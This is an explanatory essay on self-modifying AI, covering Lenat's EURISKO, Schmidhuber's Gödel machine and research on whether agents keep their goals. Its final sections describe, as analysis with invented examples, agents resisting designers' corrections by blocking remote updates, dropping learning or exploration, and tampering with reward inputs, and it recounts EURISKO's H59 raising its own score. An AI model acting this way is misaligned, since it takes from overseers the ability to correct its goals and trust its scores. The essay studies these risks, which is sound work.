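The scores had a firmer basis in Traveller, because a fleet had to win battles. But ordinary heuristics decided when a simulated battle should stop and who was likely to win, and EURISKO could in principle have changed those heuristics. It had no such control over the tournaments. Its two tournament wins are therefore much better evidence that its fleets were good than any Worth it stored. They are weaker evidence that Worth was a good way to choose heuristics, because Lenat was choosing heuristics too.

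### How much was EURISKO's own work

Lenat usually left the program running overnight on one or more machines and reviewed the results in the morning. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. At one review for every 12 hours of machine time, the 1,300 hours spent on Traveller come to about 108 reviews. The heuristics that designed the winning fleets had therefore survived both EURISKO's scoring and Lenat's judgement, and the scores partly reflected what he liked.

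Lenat divided the credit for winning 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and rules and recognized the importance of most of them, while he recognized the importance of the rest. He also caught mistakes that EURISKO would have taken much longer to correct.

Some facts support giving EURISKO a large share of the credit. Lenat had never played the game, and he gave the program a conventional fleet to start from. Experienced players jeered at EURISKO's fleets in both years because the fleets had practically no large weapons. These designs therefore seem unlikely to have been ideas that Lenat supplied.

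Other facts suggest that EURISKO's results owed much to Lenat. He chose the topic by pointing to it with a cursor, and he wrote the units that described the game. He also says that EURISKO used no new technique to draw general rules from battles, and that its apparent power came from a good choice of representation. Lenat made most of that choice, though EURISKO could add slots of its own. In mathematics, he tidied up most of the number theory concepts that EURISKO found, and in one case replaced a correct but slow method of factorizing numbers with a fast one.

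The 60/40 split is Lenat's impression, since he reports no run in which he left the program alone for the full 1,300 hours. Such a run might have produced the same fleet more slowly, or it might have got stuck on a heuristic like H59. A third tournament would at least have provided another outside test, and in the 1983 paper Lenat was looking forward to one. But he told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won again, so he withdrew the program.

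### The dispute over AM

The main published critique of this line of work is about AM, EURISKO's predecessor. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected to researchers building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, arguing that this gives others no stable base to build on. They used AM as their example because its performance was impressive but its techniques were somewhat obscure.

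The objection matters because a program's discoveries do not show what produced them. AM found prime numbers by looking for numbers with unusually few divisors. This is much more striking if a general rule, such as "look at extreme cases", was enough to lead it there than if special-purpose code carried out most of the steps. To tell which happened, a reader needs the exact rules and the code that ran them.

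Lenat and Brown replied the same year with a reassessment of both programs. They wrote that AM was apparently limited in the end by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Letting AM explore heuristics as one more field had seemed straightforward at first, but EURISKO's early failures showed Lenat that it was not. He came to credit much of AM's success to Lisp and much of EURISKO's to its slots.

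In his 1983 paper, Lenat had already written that AM's discovery of arithmetic, one of its best-known results, had little significance. His reason was that AM had started with the concept of a bag, which is a natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. A bag is a collection in which the same element can appear more than once.

The evidence for the new explanation was limited. Lenat told Johnson that the share of good concepts among AM's discoveries fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent, and that adding heuristics raised it only slightly. This fits the view that heuristics were not the whole problem, but better-chosen heuristics might have raised it further.

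Lenat also drew up criteria for subjects that suit a program like EURISKO. For example, a subject should be little explored, easy to simulate and too large to search exhaustively. Traveller and chip design met the criteria best, and EURISKO did best in them. But Lenat had derived the criteria from EURISKO's successes and failures. He admitted that this made the argument circular, and only work in new subjects could test it.

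Other researchers disagreed about how well Lenat had followed up his results. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM's behaviour a success but called the program a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had not led to a generation of automated mathematicians, but said that Lenat's attempts to explain and fix its problems were unusual in a field that tended to drop projects after a few examples.

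Both descriptions are fair. Lenat returned to AM's failures and was frank about them, but his explanation came mostly from hindsight. He could have tested it more directly by running the program without particular heuristics or slots and seeing which discoveries disappeared.

Ken Haase also built CYRANO at MIT, a new implementation of EURISKO's approach. Starting from operations on sets, it arrived at the concept of numbers and several operations on them. This suggests that results like AM's did not depend on a peculiarity of Lenat's code. But CYRANO's mathematical results do not confirm what Lenat reported about EURISKO's heuristics or its fleets.

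### The recovered source code

For decades, outsiders could not check those reports against the program. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, a programmer known as White_Flame explains that people at Stanford could get AM in the 1970s, but Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself. When people later asked him for the programs, he said he had not kept a copy of either.

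White_Flame found the code in November 2023 by searching for file names from the loading instructions in Lenat's thesis on AM. The search led to SAILDART, where Lenat's old account contained AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller. Earlier searches had missed the files because they were behind a password until Lenat died in 2023. White_Flame published the EURISKO files and put the AM files online as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*.

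EURISKO runs again in Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system Interlisp. White_Flame reports that a user called seveno4 got it working there "with almost no changes". A public repository of Lenat's code gives instructions for compiling and starting the program but reports no results.

The 1981 log shows EURISKO editing its own heuristics, testing the new versions and destroying duplicates, much as Lenat described. It also lists units named HAvoid, HAvoid2 and HAvoid2AND. These names fit the bans that EURISKO wrote after H12′ failed, but they are weak evidence of what the heuristics did. The stories of H59 and of the heuristic that deleted itself still depend on Lenat's word, as does his account of how EURISKO designed its fleets.

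The recovered files may not settle those questions. Lenat did the Traveller runs on a Xerox machine. A programmer who later worked for him recalled a copy of the system there that Lenat had been changing continuously for three years. This copy was a snapshot of the machine's memory, full of forgotten leftovers that affected the code unpredictably, and it has probably been lost. The Stanford files may therefore be an earlier or otherwise different version than the one that won the tournaments.

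*Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes restoring the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. Restoring it showed that the published version could find the steps of a proof and recognize that a proof existed, but could not assemble and print the proof. The restored versions can also be used to test the claim that a later version proved 38 of 52 theorems.

EURISKO could be tested in a similar way by starting the recovered program with its original units, letting it run unattended for several hundred hours, and then examining the heuristics with the highest Worth. This would show how well the scores work without Lenat's morning reviews. If the Traveller files are complete enough, the same test could show whether EURISKO arrives at a fleet of many small, heavily armoured ships without his help.

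## How the Gödel machine proves a rewrite useful before making it

EURISKO ran a new heuristic first and scored it afterwards. Schmidhuber counts this as a weakness of Lenat's program, which he calls "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous", and he finds a similar weakness in his own earlier self-modifying learners. All these programs measure how useful a change is after making it, which does not show that the change was the best one available.

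Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, had already objected that Lenat's program needed a person to define from time to time which concepts were interesting. They added that no earlier program had judged its changes by how fast it collected reward afterwards.

Their own method, the success-story algorithm, keeps a stack of the learner's past changes, with the time and total reward at each. At intervals it calculates the reward per unit of time since each change, and it undoes the latest change unless the rate since then is higher than the rate since the previous change. Suppose a learner changed itself at times 100 and 200, when it had collected 10 and 30 units of reward. If it has 60 units at time 300, it has averaged 0.2 since the start, 0.25 since the first change and 0.3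 since the second, so both changes stay. If it has only 50 units, the rate is 0.2 since each change, and the algorithm undoes the second. In an experiment with mathematical functions of increasing difficulty, one learner made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 were still in force at the end. The algorithm needs no human judge, but a bad change stays in force until it affects the reward measurably.

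A learner that has to collect reward over its whole life could completely test only one way of behaving, because the test would take its whole life. Schmidhuber therefore wants to replace tests with proofs of how they would turn out, wherever a proof is quicker. For example, a short proof can show that a loop halts after exactly $n$ rounds for every whole number $n$, which no number of test runs could establish.

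### The machine and its goal

Any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when it is loaded with the right software. Its hardware runs in cycles numbered $t = 1, 2, \ldots$ up to $T$, the end of the machine's life, which the designer may not know in advance. The machine's state, $s(t)$, is the string of bits in its memory and registers at cycle $t$. The environment, $Env(t)$, is everything outside the machine. A fixed rule built into the hardware determines each new state from the previous state and the previous condition of the environment.

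Four stretches of the state have names:

- *time* holds the number of the present cycle, and the hardware advances it;
- $x$ holds the latest input from the environment;
- $y$ holds the output, such as a command to a robot's motors;
- $p$ is the software.

The initial software, $p(1)$, runs a problem solver and a proof searcher side by side. The problem solver, $e(1)$, deals with the environment from the first cycle and doesn't have to be good. It can be any existing learning method, and Schmidhuber mentions Lenat's program among those that could be used. The proof searcher looks for a way to rewrite $p$ that it can prove useful.

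The utility function sets the goal. The usual choice is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward that arrives at cycle $\tau$, and the sum runs from the present cycle to the last. $E_\mu$ is the expected value under the probabilities $\mu$. The vertical bar means "given", so the expected value is calculated from the present state and environment. The machine need not know $\mu$ exactly, and the designer may specify only a set $M$ of possible distributions that contains $\mu$.

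One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends after 100 years, or earlier if its tank runs dry or it falls off a cliff. The same formula covers problems that involve little or no interaction with the outside world. A machine that has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might receive a reward of $1/t$ if it succeeds at cycle $t$.

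The sum counts actual cycles, so it includes the time the robot spends thinking. If a proof search takes half the robot's life, the result must make up for the reward the robot could have gained in that half. The designer can also choose a different utility function, such as worst-case instead of average reward, as long as it can be written formally.

### What the axioms describe

The machine needs premises about itself and its surroundings to prove anything about its own future, so its initial software contains a formal system, $\mathcal{A}$, with six kinds of axiom. The examples in the table are Schmidhuber's, except the one for the environment.

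| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each cycle changes the state | unless a certain bit calls for a jump, the address of the current instruction rises by 1 |
| Reward | the value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting | whenever two particular input bits read 11, the total reward rises by 3 |
| Environment | how the world may respond to outputs | holding a lever down pays 1 unit per cycle |
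| Uncertainty | standard rules of probability, arithmetic and the handling of bit strings | these allow theorems such as "within 15,597 cycles, the chance of a certain input will exceed 99.8 per cent" |
| Initial state | what the memory contained at cycle 1 | bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
| Utility | the goal | the formula for $u$ above |

The hardware axioms and the initial state determine what the software will do, so the machine can reason about any program it might run, including its own proof searcher. The environment axioms can be much looser, specifying only that some computer program generates the inputs, or they can describe a world that the machine can predict completely.

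The axioms describe software that includes the axioms themselves. Schmidhuber points out that software can include a program that prints that same software, so the description does not need to contain an endless series of nested copies of itself. Such a program stores a piece of text once and uses it twice, as instructions to follow and as text to print. The machine can likewise produce an axiom about any part of its initial memory when a proof needs one, without storing a second copy of the whole memory.

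### Six instructions for building proofs

The searcher tries out proof techniques, which are small programs that generate proofs, rather than writing out proofs directly. Going through all proofs in order of length takes time exponential in the length of the proof to be found. Searching through techniques can be much faster, because a technique with a loop may be a few instructions long and produce a proof with thousands of lines.

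A proof technique can do ordinary arithmetic and read any part of the state, including the code of $p$. It builds up its proof in a reserved area with six special instructions:

- `get-axiom(n)` adds the $n$th axiom to the proof.
- `apply-rule(k, m, n)` takes two earlier lines of the proof, numbers $m$ and $n$, and adds whatever follows from them by inference rule number $k$. If the rule does not fit those lines, the searcher stops the technique.
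- `delete-theorem(m)` removes a theorem to free memory, after which the proof can no longer use it.
- `set-switchprog(m, n)` copies bits $m$ to $n$ of the technique's scratch memory into *switchprog*, the place for the candidate program that would rewrite the software.
- `state2theorem(m, n)` reads bits $m$ to $n$ of the machine's actual state and adds what it finds as a theorem.
- `check()` tests whether the last theorem justifies running *switchprog* and, if it does, starts the rewrite.

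A proof technique can change the proof only through the machine's built-in instructions, so it cannot insert a line that doesn't follow from the axioms and observations. Nobody therefore has to verify the finished proof separately.

`state2theorem` is unusual because it turns an observation of the machine's memory into a theorem that can be used in a proof. In principle the machine could deduce its memory's contents by reasoning forward from cycle 1, but running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find its output. For example, a call at cycle 7,770,000 might produce the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The machine would have spent the 5,555 cycles in between on a preliminary check and on reading its clock.

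The preliminary check is needed because some parts of the memory change while the machine reads them. For example, the address of the current instruction changes because reading it requires executing further instructions. If the requested bits might change during the reading, `state2theorem` adds no theorem, because a wrong observation could contradict the axioms and make the system inconsistent.

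The division of the memory also prevents what happened in EURISKO, where H59 changed the record that determined its own score and could do so as soon as it ran. A proof technique can read the utility function, the axioms and the code of `check()`, but it can write only to its scratch memory, the proof and *switchprog*. Nothing changes the software until `check()` has accepted a proof.

### The target theorem

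`check()` looks for one particular kind of statement, the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'1'}),\, Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'0'}),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $t_1$ is the cycle in the near future when the rewrite would begin, $s(t_1)$ and $Env(t_1)$ are the state and the environment at that cycle, and $u$ is the machine's current utility function. *Switchbit* is a bit of the state that is 0 while the machine carries on as before. Only `check()` can set it to 1, which commits the machine to the rewrite.

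Here $\oplus$ means "with this bit replaced", not addition, so $s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'1'})$ is the state at $t_1$ if the switchbit were 1 and everything else were the same. The states on the two sides of the inequality differ only in that bit.

The formula means that the machine can expect more reward from running *switchprog* at cycle $t_1$ than from continuing to run $p$. *Switchprog* does not appear in the formula because it is part of the state, so the theorem always applies to the candidate stored there at that cycle.

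A proof of the target theorem only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life, so it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is useful without knowing how much reward the machine will collect.

### From a candidate to a rewrite

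One of Schmidhuber's simplest examples is an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. The machine's first problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a very general learner designed by Marcus Hutter. Before it acts, AIXI(t,l) examines every proof up to some length $L$, which takes time proportional to $L \times 2^L$. For $L = 100$ that is about $10^{32}$ steps, during which the machine receives no reward.

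The following figures are invented. Suppose the lever pays 1 unit for each cycle in which the machine holds it down, that nothing else pays, and that the axioms include both facts. A run might then go like this:

1. The searcher starts a proof technique, which writes a short program into its scratch memory. The program sets the output $y$ to "lever down", leaves it there and deletes the rest of the software. `set-switchprog` copies it into *switchprog*.
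2. The technique calls `get-axiom` for the facts about the lever and the hardware, and reads the code of $p$.
3. With `apply-rule`, it derives that *switchprog* needs at most 200 cycles to get the lever down. If $N$ cycles remain at $t_1$, running *switchprog* is worth at least $N - 200$.
4. It derives from the code of the searcher that, without the rewrite, no other candidate could get the lever down in less than 1,000 cycles. The problem solver will still be in its set-up phase then. Carrying on is therefore worth at most $N - 1{,}000$, however good the next candidate turns out to be.
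5. Since $N - 200$ is greater than $N - 1{,}000$, the last line of the proof is the target theorem for cycle $t_1$.
6. The technique calls `check()`, which recognizes the form of the theorem and looks at the clock. If too little time is left before $t_1$, it gives up and the search goes on. Otherwise it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*.
7. *Switchprog* puts the lever down and deletes the problem solver and the proof searcher.

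The wait in step 6 is necessary because the theorem concerns one particular cycle. Matching a proof's symbols against the machine's real state takes time, and a rewrite worth making at cycle 5,000 may be a bad idea by cycle 9,000.

The machine in this example ends up with almost no software. Schmidhuber accepts this outcome and remarks that in some uninteresting environments a machine maximizes reward "by becoming dumb". The rewrite is correct if the axioms are true. But if the lever stops giving reward after a week, contrary to the axioms, the machine no longer has a searcher that could detect the change.

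In more varied environments, Schmidhuber expects the machine to keep searching for proofs and to speed up parts of the search. It might also change how it divides its time between the problem solver and the proof searcher, or rewrite the problem solver to run experiments whose results are likely to justify the time and resources they use. A machine with a known life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

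The machine can change even its axioms, but Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, requires the change to be provably useful according to the old axioms. For example, the machine might store a theorem it uses often as a new axiom, so that it no longer has to derive the theorem each time.

Small changes are often easier to justify than complete rewrites. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that controls an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove quickly that the agent should set off now. The rewrite would affect only this evening and leave the route and tomorrow's plans for later.

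### How the initial search divides its time

The machine can do nothing of this kind until it finds its first proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher is called BIOPS, short for Bias-Optimal Proof Search, and he built it on a general search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The bias is a probability that the designer gives each proof technique before the search starts. If the programming language has $K$ instructions, a technique $w$ with $l(w)$ instructions can have the probability

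$$P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$$

which is the chance of producing it by picking instructions at random. Short techniques therefore get high probabilities.

BIOPS works in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every technique $w$ whose probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, one after another, for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps each, and clears the scratch memory after each one. Each technique's limit doubles from one phase to the next. The limits are necessary because some techniques never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

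With 16 instructions, a technique 5 instructions long has the probability $16^{-5} = 2^{-20}$. BIOPS first runs it in phase 20, for one step. It runs it for two steps in phase 21 and for $2^{30} \times 2^{-20} = 1{,}024$ steps in phase 30. If the technique needs 1,000 steps to complete its proof, it succeeds in phase 30.

The techniques are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps their probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The limits in phase $i$ therefore add up to at most $2^i$ steps. This gives the most that a phase can cost:

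| Instructions in the technique | Probability | Phase that allows 1,024 steps | Most steps in that phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2^{-20}$ | 30 | about $10^9$ |
| 10 | $2^{-40}$ | 50 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 40 | $2^{-160}$ | 170 | about $10^{51}$ |

A processor that performs a billion steps a second could get through phase 30 in about a second, but phase 50 could take it 13 days. A technique of 40 instructions, which is short for a program that has to prove something about a robot's whole future, has a probability of $2^{-160}$, so BIOPS does not run its first step until phase 160. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second might need more than $10^{25}$ years for phase 170. The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old.

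Schmidhuber nevertheless proves that BIOPS is asymptotically optimal. Suppose some technique $w$ can prove theorems of difficulty $k$ in $f(k)$ steps, where $k$ might be the size of the program that the theorem is about. BIOPS then needs at most a constant times $f(k)$ steps, even without being told which technique to use. The constant does not depend on $k$, so the limit on the slowdown relative to $w$ does not grow as the theorems get harder.

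The constant is proportional to $1/P(w)$ and does not depend on $k$, so the usual notation, $O(f(k))$, leaves it out. $1/P(w)$ is about a million for the technique with 5 instructions and $2^{160}$, or about $10^{48}$, for the one with 40. The search is called "asymptotically optimal" in both cases, so a reader can't tell from that term whether it will finish.

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) writes that constants beyond $2^{500}$ make no sense within this universe, and that Levin's method may be seen as an academic exercise showing how irrelevant big-O notation can be in practice. With 16 instructions to choose from, a proof technique 125 instructions long already has a constant of $2^{500}$.

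Levin's and Hutter's search procedures are fixed, so their constant-factor slowdown is permanent. A Gödel machine may be able to reduce its own slowdown, because its utility function counts every cycle, including those due to the constant factor, and its proof searcher, BIOPS, is part of the software it may rewrite. The machine can replace BIOPS with a faster searcher if it can prove that the change is worthwhile, but BIOPS must first find that proof at its original speed.

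The designer can make this easier by adding useful theorems as axioms. The machine then doesn't have to derive them, so the techniques it needs are shorter. Each instruction saved cuts the constant by a factor of 16. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add.

If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, BIOPS can also store the successful technique and let later techniques call it. If a call takes three instructions, a technique that consists of one call has a probability of $2^{-12}$, even if the stored technique has 40 instructions. BIOPS spends half of its time extending the latest success and the rest on new starts, so useless old results do not slow it down much.

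Schmidhuber tested this kind of reuse on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. He first trained the program on an easier task that also called for recursion. The program then found a change to its own search probabilities that made the search about 1,000 times faster, and within a few days it had solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. With 30 disks, the shortest solution takes more than a billion moves. The experiment shows that reuse can cut the constant greatly when the tasks are related. However, the program searched for solutions to puzzles and did not have to prove anything about its own future.

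### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's central result is that a Gödel machine can run the first useful rewrite it finds without the risk that a small improvement will block a much larger one. A greedy search does run that risk, like a climber who goes uphill at every step and ends up on a minor peak.

The Global Optimality Theorem applies to any utility function that a designer can write down formally, and it assumes that the formal system $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent. Under these conditions, if the machine runs a *switchprog* because it has proved the target theorem, then starting that *switchprog* now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

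The proof comes from reading the right-hand side of the target theorem closely. At $t_1$ the machine has two options:

1. It sets the switchbit to 1 and runs the present *switchprog*.
2. It leaves the switchbit at 0 and keeps running $p$.

But $p$ contains the proof searcher, so if the machine keeps running $p$, the searcher keeps producing candidates, and the machine will run a later one if it finds the proof. The utility of keeping $p$ therefore includes every later rewrite the searcher might find, along with the reward the machine would collect or lose while it waited. If waiting were the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it. Schmidhuber states only consistency as the assumption for this last step, but ruling out proofs of false statements also requires soundness.

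For example, the searcher might find rewrite A, which would bring 100 units of reward over the rest of the machine's life but would delete the searcher. If the searcher kept running, it would soon find rewrite B, worth 145 units after subtracting the reward lost by waiting. The target theorem for A then amounts to $100 > 145$, which no sound system can prove, so the machine does not make the greedy choice of A.

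Now suppose the searcher finds another version of A that leaves the searcher intact. The machine could make this rewrite, collect some extra reward and still go on to B, for a total of 148. The target theorem now amounts to $148 > 145$, which is true, so the machine can make the small improvement first if it finds a proof.

In the lever example, proving that *switchprog* beats the present problem solver would not have been enough. The technique also had to prove that nothing the searcher might find later would be worth the delay, which it did by bounding what any later candidate could earn. Target theorems are therefore harder to prove than one might expect from the phrase "the rewrite is useful".

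"Globally optimal" here means optimal relative to the initial proof searcher the designer chooses, as Schmidhuber notes. The theorem compares the present rewrite with what that searcher would go on to find, not with every possible program. A slow searcher therefore lowers the standard that its first rewrite has to meet. In the invented case, if the searcher needed longer than the machine's life to find B, waiting would be worth very little and the first version of A would pass.

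### Ties and later rewrites

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, with $\ge$ in place of $>$. The machine then changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The corresponding optimality theorem is that running the present *switchprog* is at least as good as waiting. The relaxed version differs from the strict one only in allowing a rewrite when there is a tie, for instance when the rewrite tidies up memory that the machine will never need.

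Allowing ties can be dangerous in a system that tests its changes. With `>=`, the invented question-answering program accepted an edit that ruined its scoring code, and the damage came with a later change. In the target theorem, both sides use the machine's current utility function and both sums run to the end of its life, so the comparison includes losses from any later change that the edit would allow.

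The same comparison normally keeps the machine from switching to a utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing, because a machine that stopped pursuing its present goal would score worse by its present utility function.

Researchers who build programs that learn to learn often think in levels. The first level solves problems, the second improves how the first learns, a third might improve the second, and there is no obvious place to stop. Schmidhuber claims that the Gödel machine collapses all of these "meta-levels" into one, because a proof that a rewrite is useful automatically takes into account its effects on all later rewrites.

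A rewrite that only makes the proof searcher faster earns no reward directly. Its value comes from helping the machine find a better problem solver sooner, either with the new searcher or with a still faster one that the new searcher finds first. The utility function adds up reward however it arises, so the machine can judge changes to the problem solver, the searcher and the way it makes changes by the same rule.

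The first rewrite may replace the searcher and even `check()` itself, which raises the worry that the next rewrite could be destructive. Schmidhuber answers this with the same argument. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful when all the future changes it prepares are taken into account. If a rewrite weakened `check()` and let in harmful changes, their expected damage would count against it in the same sum. However, to prove that a new version will make only good changes, the old version has to reason about whether it can trust the new version's proofs. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, is an obstacle to that reasoning.

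## What the Gödel machine's proof guarantees, and its limits

The Global Optimality Theorem covers only the rewrites that a Gödel machine actually makes. Once the machine has proved the target theorem for its present *switchprog*, running that program now has higher utility than continuing to search. Utility is defined by the machine's own formula $u$, and the comparison relies on the description of the machine and its world in the axioms of $\mathcal{A}$. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find such a proof, so a machine that never replaces its first problem solver also satisfies it.

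The rewrite also need not be the best of all possible programs because, as Schmidhuber notes, it is optimal only relative to the initial proof searcher. Two machines with the same hardware, axioms and utility function but different proof searchers may adopt different first rewrites, and both rewrites count as globally optimal even if one is far better than the other.

Utility is an expected value, so a correctly chosen rewrite can still turn out badly. Schmidhuber points out that an experiment may raise expected utility even if it shows that the old behaviour was best.

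### A consistent system with a false axiom

The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and a machine with consistent axioms can still prove a false target theorem. In an invented example, a robot has 1,000 days left and a battery that lasts 12 days. It earns 1 unit of reward a day at its base, where it can recharge. According to the axioms, a site ten days' drive to the north yields 3 units a day and has a charger, and nowhere else yields more than 1. A candidate *switchprog* sends the robot north for good.

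If the axioms are true, the rewrite earns 3 × 990 = 2,970 units. Suppose the machine can also prove that its searcher needs at least a day to find another candidate. Leaving a day later would earn 1 + 3 × 989 = 2,968 units, longer delays would earn even less, and staying at the base would earn 1,000. The target theorem therefore follows, and the robot leaves. But the northern site has no charger, so the robot works there for two days, earns 6 units and stops.

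The axioms in this example are consistent, because they could all be true in some world, and every step of the proof follows the rules. But the proof is unsound, because one axiom is false in the robot's world. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only if the axioms are true, or at least if the machine proves no false target theorem from them.

Consistency does rule out some mistakes. Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ proved that a certain program outputs 7 within 1,000 steps, when it really outputs 8. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains basic arithmetic, it can also derive the correct output by going through the 1,000 steps, contradicting the first result. A consistent $\mathcal{A}$ is therefore right about finite calculations like this one. But calculation can't settle whether there is a charger in the north, so no derivation can expose a mistake about it.

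An observation can expose a false axiom, but it may also make the problem worse. If the axioms imply that the robot's sensors must report a charger and the sensors report none, `state2theorem` can add that report to the proof. $\mathcal{A}$ then contains a contradiction, and the machine could prove the target theorem for any candidate.

Schmidhuber notes that probabilities avoid some of these problems. If the axioms put the chance of a charger at 99 per cent, finding none is unlikely but doesn't contradict them. The 99 per cent may still be wrong, though. In the example, leaving at once would still be worth about 2,940 units, against 2,938 for leaving a day later, so the robot would make the same trip.

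The hardware axioms can be false too. Schmidhuber says all physical hardware makes errors, and a realistic Gödel machine might have to treat every theorem as true only with some probability. Axioms that assume less, such as that some computer program generates the inputs, are more likely to be true, but they give the machine very little basis for proving that a particular action, such as driving north, is a good idea.

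### How the machine keeps its goal

A Gödel machine normally keeps its goal, because it evaluates any new utility function using its current one. It could still adopt a function that led to the same behaviour and took less time to compute.

Other researchers reached the same conclusion for agents that do not search for proofs. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly increases its expected utility, and proves that the agent will not change its utility function. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them.

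*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when Omohundro's argument fails. In its model, an agent acts in steps, and each action has two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world. The other sets the agent's next utility function or its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The agent can make any modification at any step and knows what effect it will have.

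One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of an action, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
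- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it modifies.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the modified policy will choose its actions.

The realistic agent's value for an action at step $t$ is

$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

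Here $u_t$ is the present utility function, applied to the result of the action, and $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value of everything after that. The subscript $t$ means that this value is still measured with the present utility function, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will have after the modification. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant reward per step is worth ten times that reward in total. Suppose the unmodified agent earns 0.6 per step on average, and the modified one, which no longer cares how it plays, earns 0.1. These figures are invented, and they give the following values:

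| Agent | Value without the change | Value with the change | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | makes the change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | may or may not make it |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | keeps its utility function |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. The hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by giving itself a constant utility of 1. The ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions in the situations the agent actually reaches.

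The result for realistic agents holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, whereas Hibbard's agent needed a strict gain before it would change itself. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem also allows ties. Everitt and colleagues note that the utility function does not have to penalize self-modification. A penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as a rewrite that speeds up the program without changing its behaviour.

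The Gödel machine resembles the realistic agent, since it evaluates rewrites by its present utility function and its axioms describe how the rewritten software will behave. But the result for realistic agents assumes that the first policy is already optimal, while a Gödel machine usually starts with a poor problem solver. The result therefore supports Schmidhuber's argument that such a machine will keep its goal, but it does not show that the machine can find good rewrites or correctly predict what they will do.

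### When the goal is wrong

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function and assume that this function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, keeping it is a disadvantage. The designers may try to correct the function, but a realistic agent will resist, because a version of itself with a different goal would score worse by its current one.

A Gödel machine could have the same incentive. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function counts every parcel left at a door, including the wrong door, and its designers plan to correct this next week. A rewrite that blocks remote updates would let the robot keep leaving parcels at the nearest doors, which scores higher under the current function. If the axioms describe the planned update, the machine may be able to prove, correctly and from true axioms, that blocking it is useful.

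Goal preservation can also interfere with learning. Designers might plan for an agent to start with a rough utility function and refine it as it learns what people want. Everitt and colleagues warn that if these refinements change the utility function the agent judges by, a realistic agent would rather modify itself to stop learning. The agent might also remove a rule that makes it occasionally try random actions, since these usually lower expected utility.

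An agent can also tamper with the inputs to its utility function without changing the function itself. Suppose the two input bits that earn reward in Schmidhuber's example axiom come from a button that a person presses when a robot has cleaned a room. If the robot can reach the button, a rewrite that makes it press the button all day has much higher utility than one that makes it clean faster. H59 raised its score in a similar way, by changing the names that EURISKO's formula used.

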